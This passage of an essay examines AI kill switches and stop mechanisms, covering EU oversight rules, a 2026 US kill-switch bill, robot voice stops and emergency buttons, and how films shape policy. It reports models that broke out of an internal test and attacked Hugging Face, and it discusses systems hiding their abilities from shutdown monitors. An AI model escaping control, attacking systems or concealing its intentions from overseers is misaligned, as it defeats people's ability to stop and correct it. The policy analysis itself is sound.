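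Those last words deal with the nursing android that freezes while holding a patient over a bath, since it would have to put the patient down before stopping. The article doesn't give the patient control of the switch, though. A hospital could comply by training two nurses to use it, and a patient who was alone with the android would have to call one of them.

The article doesn't mention fiction, and it reads more like factory safety rules than like any film. A spoken command could presumably count as "a similar procedure" if it worked reliably enough.

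These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case, so Article 14 may not apply to a household robot in the same way as to hiring software.

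#### The government's order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes further by letting the government order a stop. It covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company behind them earns at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down altogether. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

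Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send an order to an AI company, which would carry it out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that there would be no single button in a government building. The company would start with milder measures, such as slowing the system down, and go further only if those weren't enough. It would also have to preserve the model so somebody could restart it later.

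The government had already stopped two models in a clumsier way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at login, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month.

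The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, justify the bill with that episode and with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. They don't mention films in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). In it, one supporter says Congress should ensure "humans remain the ones who can say stop". He sounds like Helen Benson, but he is speaking figuratively. The legal writer Yona, however, introduces the bill through *The Terminator*, much as journalists introduced the paper on interruptible machines.

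The bill might not have covered the July attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke out. The government could argue that the test ended when they escaped, at least if it counted as red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill also applies to companies that make the system in question available to others, and one of the models was unreleased. Homeland Security could revise by rule which companies and systems the bill covers, but not what counts as an incident.

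The bill also suits a rebellious machine better than one following a hidden order. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Capricorn intended everything the Host did, so by this definition he never lost control of them. Another trigger is a system hiding its abilities or intentions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. That could apply to a machine like Ash if somebody was monitoring him. But if the developer had planted the order, the government would be relying on that same developer to carry out the shutdown, although it could inspect the results.

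In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

### A robot that stops when anyone says "stop"

Elon Musk has suggested something close to a stop phrase for Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. In an interview with Chris Anderson of TED in April 2022, he said the robot should have a chip that nobody could update remotely, so that it would halt if anyone said "stop, stop, stop". When he announced the robot in 2021, he also promised that people would be able to run away from it and "most likely overpower it". His spoken stop command closely resembles Gort's phrase, but nobody has shown that he got the idea from a film.

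His proposal avoids the dilemma of secrecy by letting everyone use the phrase. That makes sense for a robot that folds laundry, since an unnecessary stop does little harm. "Stop" is a common word, so someone saying it on television might halt the robot by accident, though requiring the word three times would help.

The chip is meant to prevent the problem Gemma has with M3GAN, whose software receives the command but doesn't obey it. The chip must be able to recognise the word and cut the motors without the robot's main software. If it depends on that software to detect the word and send a signal, the signal may never arrive. A separate chip would protect owners if the maker later tried to remove the stop with a software update, but not if the maker had left a loophole in the chip at the factory.

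A voice stop is also useless to someone who can't speak. Ash tries to kill Ripley by forcing a magazine into her mouth, and a patient recovering from a stroke may be unable to say the word. A button helps anyone with a free hand, so a home robot would ideally have both a button and a voice stop. EU machinery rules treat even a physical emergency stop as a back-up to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

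The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, has a handheld controller with a button combination that stops the robot. Its joints go slack with some resistance, so it sinks or falls unless someone is holding it. The company 1X has focused more on making contact less harmful. Its home robot, NEO, has a soft covering and motors that pull on artificial tendons, which should reduce the damage it does before anyone stops it.

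The maker could also stop the robot remotely. In an article for IBM, Gomstyn and Jonker quote Shobhit Varshney, a consultant there, as saying that Tesla can stop its cars this way and that companies could do the same with rogue robots. This would help a family who couldn't get near the machine. But it needs a working connection, which the robots in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* share with the program controlling them. It also leaves the decision with the maker, while Musk's chip lets anyone in the room stop the robot.

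### The complaint that films cause overreaction

An article in a Santa Clara law journal argues that killer-robot films distort policy. For decades, films and television have shown machines that rebel or malfunction and kill people, and social science research suggests that such stories give audiences a negative view of AI. Frightened people then favour drastic measures, such as a moratorium or a licensing agency. A moratorium may be hard to lift once people are used to it, and licences can protect established companies from competition. The article concludes that policymakers should allow for the influence of science fiction before making decisions.

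The argument is weakest where it moves from audiences to lawmakers. The surveys and experiments only partly support the claim that films make the public fearful, and there would still need to be evidence that lawmakers acted on that fear. Even then, a fear that came from a film might be justified. Whether a moratorium is a mistake depends on how dangerous AI is and how much harm the moratorium itself would do.

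The best evidence that a film can influence government policy is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan saw it and asked his most senior general whether this could happen, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016). The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse. The inquiry led to a 1984 directive on the security of government computers.

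In this case the influence of fiction is documented. But Reagan's staff confirmed that the danger was real before acting, so the directive is a poor example of overreaction. It also dealt with people breaking into computers rather than computers attacking people.

The evidence is thinner for kill switches. Critics of the 2026 bill do accuse Congress of overreacting, but to a real event. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports the concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", meaning the attack on Hugging Face. If films have made lawmakers more likely to support such measures, the effect hasn't been very strong, since California's was vetoed and the EU has postponed its own. Carpenter's research even suggests the opposite effect, since comparisons with films made charities reluctant to take up the issue of autonomous weapons and gave supporters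 of the weapons an easy way to mock them.

### The complaint that an easy stop causes complacency

The opposite complaint is that fiction makes stopping a machine look too easy. Someone who has watched three words halt Gort may assume that a real robot would have a similar phrase, and worry less about how it was built.

The 2016 headlines are probably the best evidence that the idea of a kill switch can reassure people more than it should. TechRadar told readers not to panic, citing the paper's result, though that result didn't address most ways of losing control. The articles used films to illustrate the threat, but neither HAL nor Skynet has an easy off switch, so readers who were reassured by the button had to overlook what happens in those films.

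Some experts are equally confident. Gomstyn and Jonker list ordinary tools that they think would defeat the robots in well-known films. Ben Gelman, a data scientist at the security firm Sophos, tells them that a lot of these plots become "almost trivial" with geofencing, which keeps a device inside a set area. In *Subservience*, one of their examples, geofencing might have kept Alice's body at home, but the manufacturer itself takes the body away, and she escapes by uploading her program to the manufacturer's computers. Restricting her network connections, which Gomstyn and Jonker also recommend, would have been more useful.

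Their confidence comes from engineering, and they think the films exaggerate the danger. Phaedra Boinodiris, who leads IBM Consulting's work on trustworthy AI, worries instead that people watching for HAL will overlook harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions.

Field's survey shows that some people with machine-learning experience believe we can always turn AI off, but no study has yet traced that belief to a film.

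The risk of complacency is clearer in the laws themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a legal requirement could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet without trying to do better. He gives no example from AI, and companies might do even less without a requirement. But his worry is reasonable, because a company that can shut down every computer it owns could still be unable to stop a copy of its model running on someone else's.
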